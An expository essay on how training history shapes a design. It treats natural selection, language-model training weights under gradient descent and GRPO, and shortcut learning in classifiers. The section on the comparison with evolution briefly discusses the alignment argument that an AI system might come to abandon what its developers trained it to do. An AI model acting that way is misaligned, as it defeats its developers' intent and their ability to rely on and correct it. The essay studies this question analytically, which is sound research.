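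Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini give two reasons for the fourth premise. First, whether a trait helps depends heavily on the animal and its circumstances. Being large helps some animals and harms others, so no law could say that large size is favoured. Second, they think a theory of selection should describe what all cases of selection have in common, and they doubt that the cases share anything substantial. Fodor compares selection to getting rich, which people do by inheritance, hard work, luck or robbery, and he does not expect a general theory of that either.

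Replying to reviewers in a later edition of their book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that one of two coextensive traits may cause fitness while the other does nothing. They agree that scientists can often find out which is which. But they argue that the theory of natural selection does not explain the difference, because on their reading the process responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and these are identical for coextensive traits. Sober answers that several passages in the book do make the stronger claim that they now reject.

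### Causes and mechanisms

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took the book to deny that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. They thought this would threaten the distinction between cause and correlation throughout science. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they accept the distinction and know how to apply it. For example, someone who gets drunk on whisky with ice can find out which one is responsible by trying each alone.

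Sober objects that they cannot accept this method for whisky and reject it for selection. "Selection for" is just a name for a causal relation between a trait and reproductive success. Biologists can study that relation by the same method, for instance by muffling a heart's noise while letting it pump. When two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable either one, or both, in a laboratory and compare the results.

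Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that scientists can run experiments because they have minds, whereas natural selection has none. Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, shows why this does not help them. He imagines animals whose outer colour always goes with a particular colour of some hidden internal part. A predator spots one of the badly camouflaged animals and eats it. The outer colour helped to cause that death and the inner colour did not, even though the two always occur together. The same can be true of a thousand deaths. When the better-camouflaged animals leave more young and the young inherit their colours, both colours become more common. These events are enough to make the outer colour the only one that was selected for.

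Godfrey-Smith argues that the counterfactuals summarise what biologists learn by studying how the animal lives and dies, so biologists do not need to examine imaginary histories first. Sober makes a related point with the example of a woman who slips on a banana skin and falls. Saying that she fell because she slipped describes something that actually happened, even if it also implies that she would not have fallen otherwise.

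Fodor came close to accepting this for the sorting toy, which he remembered as sorting balls by shape. In an earlier paper that Sober quotes, he writes that the structure of the toy's mechanism makes the counterfactuals true. But then a mechanism can do what the second premise says only minds and laws can do. If holes of a certain size can make it true that balls passed because they were small, a predator's eyes can make it true that moths survived because they were dark. Fodor instead concluded that there could be no general theory of selection because the mechanisms are so varied.

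Sober's counterexample to the fourth premise is a model of sex ratios that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a simplified version, mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and each child has one father and one mother. Suppose a generation contains 60 males and 40 females, who together have 120 children. The males then average two children each and the females three. A parent with ten daughters can expect 30 grandchildren, while a parent with ten sons can expect only 20. So there is selection for producing daughters whenever males are in the majority, and for producing sons whenever females are.

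This generalisation supports counterfactuals without naming a particular species or place. It also answers the worry about context, because it includes the relevant circumstances. Sober agrees with Fodor that selection for an even sex ratio and selection for altruism may have little in common, but he thinks a theory can consist of many such models. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that mathematical models of this kind are not even meant to be causal explanations. That is hard to accept here, because the model derives the advantage of daughters from the number of children each sex has, and this number affects how many grandchildren a parent has.

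They have a better point about definitions. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for because it causes reproductive success explains nothing. But biologists want to explain why a trait became common. If camouflage made some bears better hunters, and these bears ate better and left more cubs that inherited it, then those causes explain why camouflage spread. This explanation doesn't need the word "selection", which Godfrey-Smith suggests dropping wherever it causes confusion.

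So the argument fails against natural selection, but it does show that a biologist cannot tell from a trait's correlation with success whether that trait is the one that mattered, no matter how many animals they count.

### Separating properties that history joined

In one of their letters to the London Review of Books, Coyne and Kitcher imagine that, by some accident, all the polar bears with a useful mutation for pale fur, and no others, were born on a Thursday. Birth on a Thursday would then correlate perfectly with success but play no part in catching seals, so anyone who knew how the bears hunted could rule it out as the property selected for.

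Whiteness and camouflage are harder to separate, because both were involved in selection. A polar bear matches the snow by being white, much as a frog gets food by catching flies. Coyne and Kitcher think nobody has to choose between the two properties. The philosopher Tim Lewens, also writing to the London Review of Books, proposed dyeing some bears green. If they did just as well, that would be evidence that their fur was selected for its warmth and that its colour was a by-product. If they did worse, the experiment would not show whether whiteness or camouflage had mattered, since a green bear in the snow has neither.

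To separate whiteness from camouflage, an experimenter would have to change the background and not the bear. A white bear on brown ground is still white but no longer matches its surroundings, so if it hunts badly there, camouflage was what mattered. Fodor accepts that such an experiment would distinguish the two hypotheses. Simon Blackburn, another of the letter writers, thinks ptarmigan and mountain hares provide a similar natural experiment because their colour changes with the seasons. Fodor objects that hares had no influence on the evolution of bears. That is true, but hares can still be evidence about how camouflage works.

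A dye used in these experiments might smell, and so change two properties at once. Experiments on living animals also show only what a trait does now, which may differ from what it did when it first spread. The biologist Steven Rose gives the example of feathers, which kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly. Plucking a modern bird would show that it needs feathers to fly, but not that feathers first spread because they helped with flight. To draw conclusions about the past, a biologist also needs evidence that the mechanism was the same then.

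A complete history could show which property was selected for if it described the mechanism as well as the outcome, for example by tracing the light from a bear's fur to a seal's eye and recording how the seal reacted. A list of animals, their traits and how many offspring each had would not be enough. Someone could shake Sober's toy a million times and record the colour, size and final position of every ball, and the record would fit sorting by colour and sorting by size equally well. Measuring the holes would settle the question, and so would adding one small red ball and shaking the toy again.

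## The effective training distribution

A language model's effective training distribution consists of the features of its past training that shaped it, weighted by how much each one influenced the result. The model's developers could in principle calculate this distribution, because they wrote the rule that adjusts the model. Biologists have to work out how selection acted on polar bears, and Tooby and Cosmides could only describe the equivalent distribution for human ancestors.

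The term "effective training distribution" has no settled definition in machine learning. Here it means the regularities that shaped the learner, weighted by how often they occurred in training and by the updates they caused. A regularity is any statistical relation in the data that a learner could use to predict or to earn reward, such as "yours sincerely" tending to come near the end of a letter.

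Researchers have used related ideas for narrower purposes. The closest precedent, *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023), treats learning from weighted examples as equivalent to learning from a new distribution, whose density is proportional to the weight times the original density. If half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs, and each dog counts three times, the learner is in effect training on a set that is three-quarters dogs. *Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training* (2026) uses a similar product for diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. It multiplies how often training samples each noise level by that level's weight, and calls the result the "effective allocation". *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification*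 (2026) counts "effective epochs", the number of examples used in updates divided by the size of the dataset.

In the first two cases, researchers set the weights. A training distribution analogous to the ancestral composite also needs weights that nobody chose, because they depend on how the model responded to each example as it learned.

### From ancestral conditions to training data

Each part of the 1990 definition has a rough equivalent in training.

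| In the ancestral composite | In the effective training distribution |
|---|---|
| How often ancestors encountered a condition | How often a regularity occurs in the data that the model processed |
| The condition's consequences for fitness | The size of the updates it caused |
| The organism's existing design | The model's current parameters |
| The period in which selection built or maintained the adaptation | The phase of training that built or maintained the behaviour |

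Frequency is the simplest of the four, as long as it is counted over the data the model processed, including repeats, rather than the data the developers had stored.

The stake of an ancestral condition was the advantage it gave one design over another. A gradient makes a similar comparison between the model as it is and slightly different versions of it. A high loss doesn't by itself push the model in a consistent direction. Suppose the training text includes a long list of fair coin flips. No model can predict fresh flips, so the average loss is always at least 0.69 nats per flip. Once the model gives heads a probability of one half, the heads and the tails push it equally hard in opposite directions. The flips are then like the fertiliser in the field of grass, which changed the number of seeds without favouring either type of plant.

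What a model can learn from its data depends on its current parameters, just as an animal that could not see red could not use the colour of ripe fruit. A text-only model gets no update from the photograph beside a news story. More often, the parameters matter because they determine what the model still has to learn.

A phase of training corresponds to a period of selection. Olmo 3 presumably learned its grammar mostly in pretraining, while fine-tuning had more influence on how it answers questions. Each behaviour therefore has its own effective training distribution, just as each adaptation has its own EEA. Referring to a single distribution for the whole model is shorthand, as is referring to a single EEA for a species.

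*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) comes close to a weighting for one behaviour. It looks for the training weights that would most reduce the loss on a small set of target examples, usually after a single update. The same training data can therefore have different weights for different targets. However, the method aims to choose data for future training rather than to describe a past run.

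### How hard an example pulls

The update rule for gradient descent can be written with a separate term for each example. With θₜ for the parameters at step t, ηₜ for the step size, B for the number of examples in the batch and ℓ for the loss on one example, the update is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₜ)

The effective weight of an example x is the total size of its contributions, summed over the steps at which it appears:

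W(x) = Σₜ (ηₜ/B) ‖∇ℓ(x; θₜ)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the gradient. Because the formula depends on θₜ, the same sentence can change the model a lot early in training and hardly at all later. The formula is exact for the plain update rule but approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step according to earlier gradients.

A hypothetical spam filter shows how far these weights can depart from frequency. The filter uses a raw score to compute the probability p that an email is spam, and the label y is 1 for spam and 0 for an ordinary message. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score has size |p − y|, which is one minus the probability the filter assigned to the correct label. The training set holds 900 routine emails, which the filter already handles well, and 100 of an unfamiliar kind.

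| Emails | Number | Probability of correct label | Pull per email | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60 |

The unfamiliar emails make up a tenth of the data and supply 87% of the pull. If the filter later reaches 0.95 on them and stays at 0.99 on the others, the unfamiliar emails' total pull falls to 5 units and their share to about 36%, even though the training set has not changed.

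This calculation leaves out the direction of each pull. Two emails can pull equally hard towards different changes, and opposite pulls cancel. By the same count, 100 coin flips would contribute 50 units but produce no overall change in the model. The calculation also measures the pull only at the filter's output. In a simple filter with one parameter for each word, the gradient for "invoice" is p − y multiplied by the number of times the word occurs, so for the same p − y, an email that uses the word ten times pulls that parameter ten times as hard as one that uses it once. In a deep network, the signals inside the network affect the gradients in a similar way.

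An example with a low weight can still be necessary. The routine emails have little influence on the filter's updates because it already handles them well. If an update from the unfamiliar emails made the filter worse at the routine ones, the routine emails' influence would grow until it recovered. The routine emails resemble the later periods that Tooby and Cosmides include in an EEA, when selection maintained an existing design.

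Some training methods now choose examples during training, so the data that update a model differ from the data it processes, and a list of files would not show the difference. Cheng, Li and Bian (2025), in *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling*, select examples within each batch based on how their losses have been changing, which avoids much of the gradient computation. The method for classifying heart recordings in *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification* updates the model on a shrinking subset of uncertain examples, then returns to the full dataset for a final pass.

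### Rewards within a group

A common method of reinforcement learning, for tasks with checkable answers, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and an automatic checker gives every attempt a reward R, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The program then calculates each attempt's "advantage" from the average reward μ and the standard deviation σ of the group:

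Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

A positive advantage makes the tokens in an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) Those rewards then don't change the model, although the log still records them with the task and the eight answers.

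| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that σ also sets the size of the update. For rewards of 0 and 1, one group's contribution to the update equals σ times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of the correct attempts and that of the incorrect ones. σ therefore has much the same role as |p − y| in the spam filter. It is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all or none are.

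Groups in which every attempt gets the same result, which Bay and Yearick call silent, are very common. A model that solves a task 95% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. From one Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of the problems would give a silent group with eight attempts, and 17% would with 64. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses the log of a training run on competition maths, in which 58.8% of 16,882 steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

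Which tasks provide no training signal depends on the model, because a task can be too hard for one model and too easy for another. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports figures for three sizes of Qwen3 over the first 200 training steps. With the smallest, about 34% of attempts belonged to groups with mixed results and 61% to groups in which every attempt failed. With the larger two, 44% to 49% belonged to mixed groups, and the groups that provided no signal shifted towards tasks that the model always solved.

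The parameters can still change when a group is silent, because many training programs include a penalty, independent of the rewards, that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect with 190 maths problems on which 512 attempts had all succeeded or all failed. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

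The weights also depend on the training code. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, leaves out the division by σ, so in a group with two successes the advantages become +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, the problems the Llama model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the total pull under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. That simulation used a toy model with one adjustable number per problem, so the formula is better supported than the exact percentages.

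### Data that the model generates

A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own attempts, so each update changes the data for the next one. A strategy the model never tries cannot earn a reward, whatever tasks the developers supply. Once the model has mastered a task, that task stops contributing to the updates, even if the program keeps presenting it.

Developers have responded by filtering the tasks. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more tasks until it has enough mixed ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that generating the discarded answers has already used compute. It proposes predicting each task's difficulty before the model generates answers, and keeping only tasks of intermediate difficulty. Estimates made before training go out of date as the model improves, so the predictor has to keep learning during training.

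*ReNCE* (2026) filters more aggressively. At each step it uses only tasks on which at least half of the attempts fail and at least one succeeds. It permanently removes tasks that the model solves more than 80% of the time, but other excluded tasks can return later. For tasks without a simple right answer, *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) measures how much the model's certainty about each token varies between attempts. It scores each query by its most variable tokens and keeps roughly the top tenth of queries, along with some hard cases. Training on a few hundred of these queries worked better than training on the whole collection, which collapsed.

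Stronger filtering does not always help. In the smaller-scale experiments of *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), plain GRPO did better than a version that replaced silent groups with informative ones.

Occasionally a few examples come to dominate training, as the rare droughts dominated selection for the water-saving kidney. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a method that cuts short some overlong answers and recalculates their rewards, which restores reward differences in some groups that would otherwise contribute nothing to training. The method shortens few answers, but they increasingly dominate training as the model masters more tasks and other groups stop contributing.

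In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested how well the number of useful groups explains what a model learns. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,023 maths problems, in five separate runs with eight attempts per problem. An earlier study had sorted some of the problems into easy, learnable and "unlearnable" sets.

| Problems | Useful steps per run | Rise in reward per 100 steps |
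|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |

The "unlearnable" problems did improve, but slowly. They had about two-thirds as many useful steps as the learnable ones but improved at little more than a third of the rate. Of the 156 problems in this part of the analysis, 35 had at least as many useful steps as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Dividing by σ did not slow improvement on the hard problems either, since it scaled up their advantages slightly more than those of the easy ones.

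Gradient direction may be part of the explanation. The gradients from "unlearnable" problems agreed with one another less than those from easy problems, so they may have cancelled out more. Some of that difference arose because hard problems supply fewer correct answers for estimating a gradient. When Chakma and colleagues matched the number of answers, the ratio between the two levels of agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.5. The correct answers to hard problems may also have contained weak reasoning that taught the model little, but the researchers could not check this because they had not saved the text of the answers.

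They also compared two ways of excluding hard problems from training. One removed about 5% of the usable signal and the other about 28%, but the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy on unseen problems. The experiment was not sensitive enough to show that the models were equally good, but it is a reason not to assume that a large change in the weights produces an equally large change in what the model can do.

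### Frequencies, weights and regularities

The effective training distribution has three layers, which require different evidence. Frequencies come from a log of the data and the order in which the model processed them. If the training method discards examples, the log also has to record which ones. In reinforcement learning, it has to include the model's own answers.

Calculating effective weights also requires the training code and the model's parameters at each step. If the developers kept a checkpoint, a researcher can load it, run an example through it and calculate the gradient. Checkpoints are usually many steps apart, so the effective weights in between are estimates. Repeating the whole training run would fill the gaps, but it would take about as much computation as the original run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the full gradient of a single example has 32 billion numbers. An effective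 weight reduces them to one, so it does not show which behaviour the example changed. Researchers try to estimate that with influence functions and related methods.

Neither the data nor the weights contain a list of regularities. Suppose that the 100 unfamiliar emails are all fake invoices from web addresses registered within the past week. The weights show that these emails changed the filter, but it might now respond to the wording, the new addresses or both. In a very simple filter with one parameter for each feature, a researcher could see that the parameters for both had risen. A large network has no parameter labelled "invoice", so the researcher would have to test the trained filter with a genuine invoice from a new address and a fake one from an old address, much as someone could test Sober's toy with a small red ball.

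A researcher with the data can count any regularity, but only after thinking of it. The naturalist in the desert had the same problem with moonlight and predation. The researcher also can't count everything, because thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, and many regularities, such as the tendency of replies to be shorter than the messages they answer, are not contained in any single document.

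### Disputes over the comparison with evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that human evolution is a poor guide to AI training. In his view, evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and sources of reward, and each person then acquires their own values over a lifetime. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it becomes more likely to eat it again, as expected from that reward. People today and people in the Pleistocene are therefore products of separate training runs, not humans trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope adds that, even at a conservative two updates per second, the brain makes over a billion updates in the time evolution makes one. On this account, the best human parallel to training a model is one person's learning.

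Pope's objection is strong against anyone who infers from modern contraception that an AI system will abandon what its developers trained it to do. It also exposes a weakness in the analogy between ancestral environments and training data. Selection built the Westermarck mechanism, but the mechanism works on a person's experience in early childhood, and a model's training data resemble that experience more than they resemble the ancestral past. The nearest equivalent of the evolved mechanism is the network's architecture and training code, which people designed.

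The mapping can still hold despite this concession, because it explains how a history shaped a design, and that kind of explanation works for any process that makes many small changes in response to conditions, including a person's learning. Pope's point also applies less to eyes and kidneys, which the 1990 definition covers too, because selection settled their basic design before birth.

One reply to Pope instead compares pretraining to evolutionary history and reading a prompt to a lifetime, because a language model can adapt to a prompt without any change to its parameters. If so, a model has something like both levels, but the log comes from pretraining.

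In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the writer Kaj Sotala questions the common claim that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds from all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale version of the gene leaves 45 copies for every one at the start, and the dark version leaves 32.5. These numbers are the two versions' fitnesses, and they show how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the aim was fitness.

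This supports the mapping, which treats consequences for fitness as a weight, not as what organisms came to want. Similarly, reward in reinforcement learning is a number that scales a gradient in the update, and it contains no description of what the model did to receive it.

Sotala also expects AI systems to be more likely than evolved organisms to do what they were selected to do, because developers can keep their criterion fixed, whereas evolution kept changing what it selected for. Dark moths, for example, did better than pale ones when soot covered English cities and worse when the air cleared. Critics reply that the traits in his examples were not arbitrary, because moths of either colour spread when their colour helped them to survive. They add that a program learning to play Go may pick up a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it when the opponents improve, although the reward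 for winning never changes. Sotala answers that the program's rewards still push it consistently towards winning positions, whereas bacteria may face selection for producing a toxin and later selection against it.

Because of the silent groups, a fixed criterion probably guarantees less than Sotala hopes. Even if a checker applies the same rule throughout training, the tasks that update the model change as it improves. Several ways of answering may also earn the same reward.

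Others have disputed how to measure evolutionary success. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that a marine bacterium comes first by number of individuals, trees by mass, and algae and grasses by flow of energy. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that humans are an enormous success. A critic objects that selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency, whatever their absolute number. According to one reply to the first post, the main lesson for AI is only that a learning process with a given reward need not produce a learner that wants that reward, and this does not depend on which species wins. But the weighting does matter when describing training data. The unfamiliar emails made up 10% of the data by number and 87% by pull, and both figures are correct.

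Some also argue that AI training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and the behaviour to reward. They point out that dogs were bred over thousands of years to live with people, and that most dogs rarely attack anyone unprovoked. They admit that breeding is cruder than training, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear.

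Breeding is the better comparison for frequencies, because a breeder decides which animals live in which conditions, much as a developer decides how much code or poetry goes into the data. The comparison is less useful for regularities. The Russian fox breeders could judge a fox by its behaviour and ignore its floppy ears, but a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer reinforces whatever the model did on that attempt, including anything incidental to the answer.

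## Shortcuts and spurious correlations in trained models

Researchers have found many trained models that depend on features unrelated to the task. In most of these cases, the training data contained both the misleading feature and the one the designers wanted the model to use, and only a further experiment showed which one it used.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and overfitting

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the correct answer to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as the designers intend. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Shortcuts are therefore properties of the trained model, and a dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

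A spurious correlation can reflect a real pattern in the world or come from the way someone collected the data. The survey's running example is a set of photographs that a model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so their photographs tend to have water in the background. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from data collection. Which feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the model had to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one.

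*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known general account, classifies decision rules by the data on which each rule works. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same correlations. A shortcut, which relies on one of these correlations, therefore works on the test set but fails on data in which the correlation no longer holds.

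| Type of rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data with the correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of individual training examples, so its errors show up in an ordinary test on held-out examples. A model may also misjudge a bird because the picture is blurred, but it will make that mistake about equally often over land and over water. A model that relies on the background as a shortcut makes its mistakes where the background suggests the wrong kind of bird.

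Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

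Animals also solve tasks in ways that experimenters did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. This account comes from a personal communication, so it is more an illustration than evidence. A better-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

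More than a century ago, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with machines, because a good test score is weak evidence of an ability if a shortcut would have produced the same score.

### A thousand pictures of birds

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The background matches the label in 950 of them, and every bird is clear enough to identify. At least three rules would then fit the training data well.

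| Rule | Training pictures | Similar new pictures | Pictures with balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Background, with the 50 exceptions memorised | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Bird only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dataset lists both cues for every picture but does not record which one a model used. A perfect training score rules out the first rule but fits the other two. The second is a real possibility because, according to the survey, networks with many parameters may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut. On new pictures of the same kind, the scores of the last two rules differ by only five percentage points. If one bird in twenty were too blurred to identify and the bird rule failed on those, that difference would disappear, and only pictures with balanced backgrounds would tell the rules apart.

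The 50 exceptions influence training out of proportion to their number. Suppose that the model has so far learned only the background and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label that usually goes with it. By the measure from the spam filter, each of the 950 ordinary pictures then pulls with a force of 0.05 and each exception with a force of 0.95, so each group pulls with a total force of 47.5. The two groups pull the model's reliance on the background in opposite directions, and these pulls cancel. But all 1,000 pictures pull towards using the bird, because the bird always matches the label, and the exceptions supply half of that pull.

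If the background agreed with the label in every picture, the model could become almost certain of the label from the background alone. Once it gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, all 1,000 pictures together would supply only 10 units of pull towards the bird, and that figure would keep falling as the model grew more certain. A few exceptions therefore sustain the pull, provided that the network can detect the bird at all.

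### Predictivity and availability

A network's reliance on a feature depends as much on how easily the network can pick it out as on how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity. They built artificial datasets in which they could set each property separately, because earlier experiments had mostly varied predictivity.

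Each example had two hidden features. The "core" feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so no more often than that. The researchers converted the two features into a list of 100 numbers, which was the network's only input. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the list, relative to the core feature's, by factors that reached at least 64. They trained the network on 3,200 examples, tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, and averaged the results over ten runs.

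Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable in such data because the shortcut carries real information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut, which was the more available feature. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if the shortcut was the worse predictor. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and networks without nonlinear steps between their layers had relatively little.

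A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same ordering. Let a be a feature's availability and μ the distance of its average from the dividing line between the two labels, in standard deviations. A linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative signals to zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product:

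a × μ

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 24% more available. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time (μ of about 0.25) would have to be about five times as available as the core feature. These thresholds are rough at best. The derivation assumes that the features vary little around their averages, and it replaces the network's formula with a simpler one. The difference between the two features also appears only in the ninth derivative.

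The experiments with images are more persuasive. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the waterbird task, with the bird indicating the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing its colour. Each change raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures. A network that judged whether faces were "attractive" depended similarly on whether the person was smiling.

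Anyone can calculate predictivity from the dataset alone by counting, but availability also depends on the network, much as the usefulness of a fruit's colour depends on the eyes of the animal looking for it.

### A proof for the XOR problem

Some features are harder to use because they exist only as a combination of inputs. In the exclusive or (XOR) problem, each input is either +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither input alone predicts the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a third input that agrees with the label in most examples and fills the remaining inputs with noise. The third input corresponds to the background, and the combination of the first two corresponds to the bird.

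They prove what happens when a network with one hidden layer learns from this data by gradient descent, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The network's dependence on the third input grows exponentially almost from the start. Its response to the XOR combination also grows, but from a much smaller base. Soon the network classifies the ordinary examples so confidently that they barely change its weights, which suppresses further learning of the combination. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions. This remains true after training on about as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when the third input is uninformative.

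Psychologists call a similar pattern in animals the blocking effect. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light means food, it sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food just as well.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that, as the number of inputs grows, the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by the logarithm of that number. The first phase, in which the spurious feature takes the lead, does not need this assumption, but the later suppression does. The proof also places conditions on the width of the network, the batch size, the step size and the starting parameters.

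For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation rather than a full proof. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, some neurons learned the XOR combination after about 500 steps, and it could overtake the spurious feature. The network still kept the spurious feature, with some neurons responding to it and others to the XOR combination.

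The simplified calculation follows a single neuron. With λ for the share of exceptions and w for the initial strength of the XOR feature, the time until that feature catches up is:

T = ln(√γ / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The spurious feature stops growing when the model's confidence in it reaches 1 − λ. For the bird pictures this is 0.95, the value at which the pulls cancelled. If w is 0.01, catching up takes about three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%, and about 22 times as long with 0.1%. So two developers with the same kinds of data could end up with models that rely on different features if one stops training earlier.

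### Hospitals in chest X-rays

A clear practical example comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

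They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. When they pooled the Mount Sinai and NIH images, a rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied over 90% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. Within each source, where identifying the hospital could not help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. Overfitting does not explain the difference, since none of the test images were used in training.

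To test whether the network was using a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients each. In every set, half of the patients came from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
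|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

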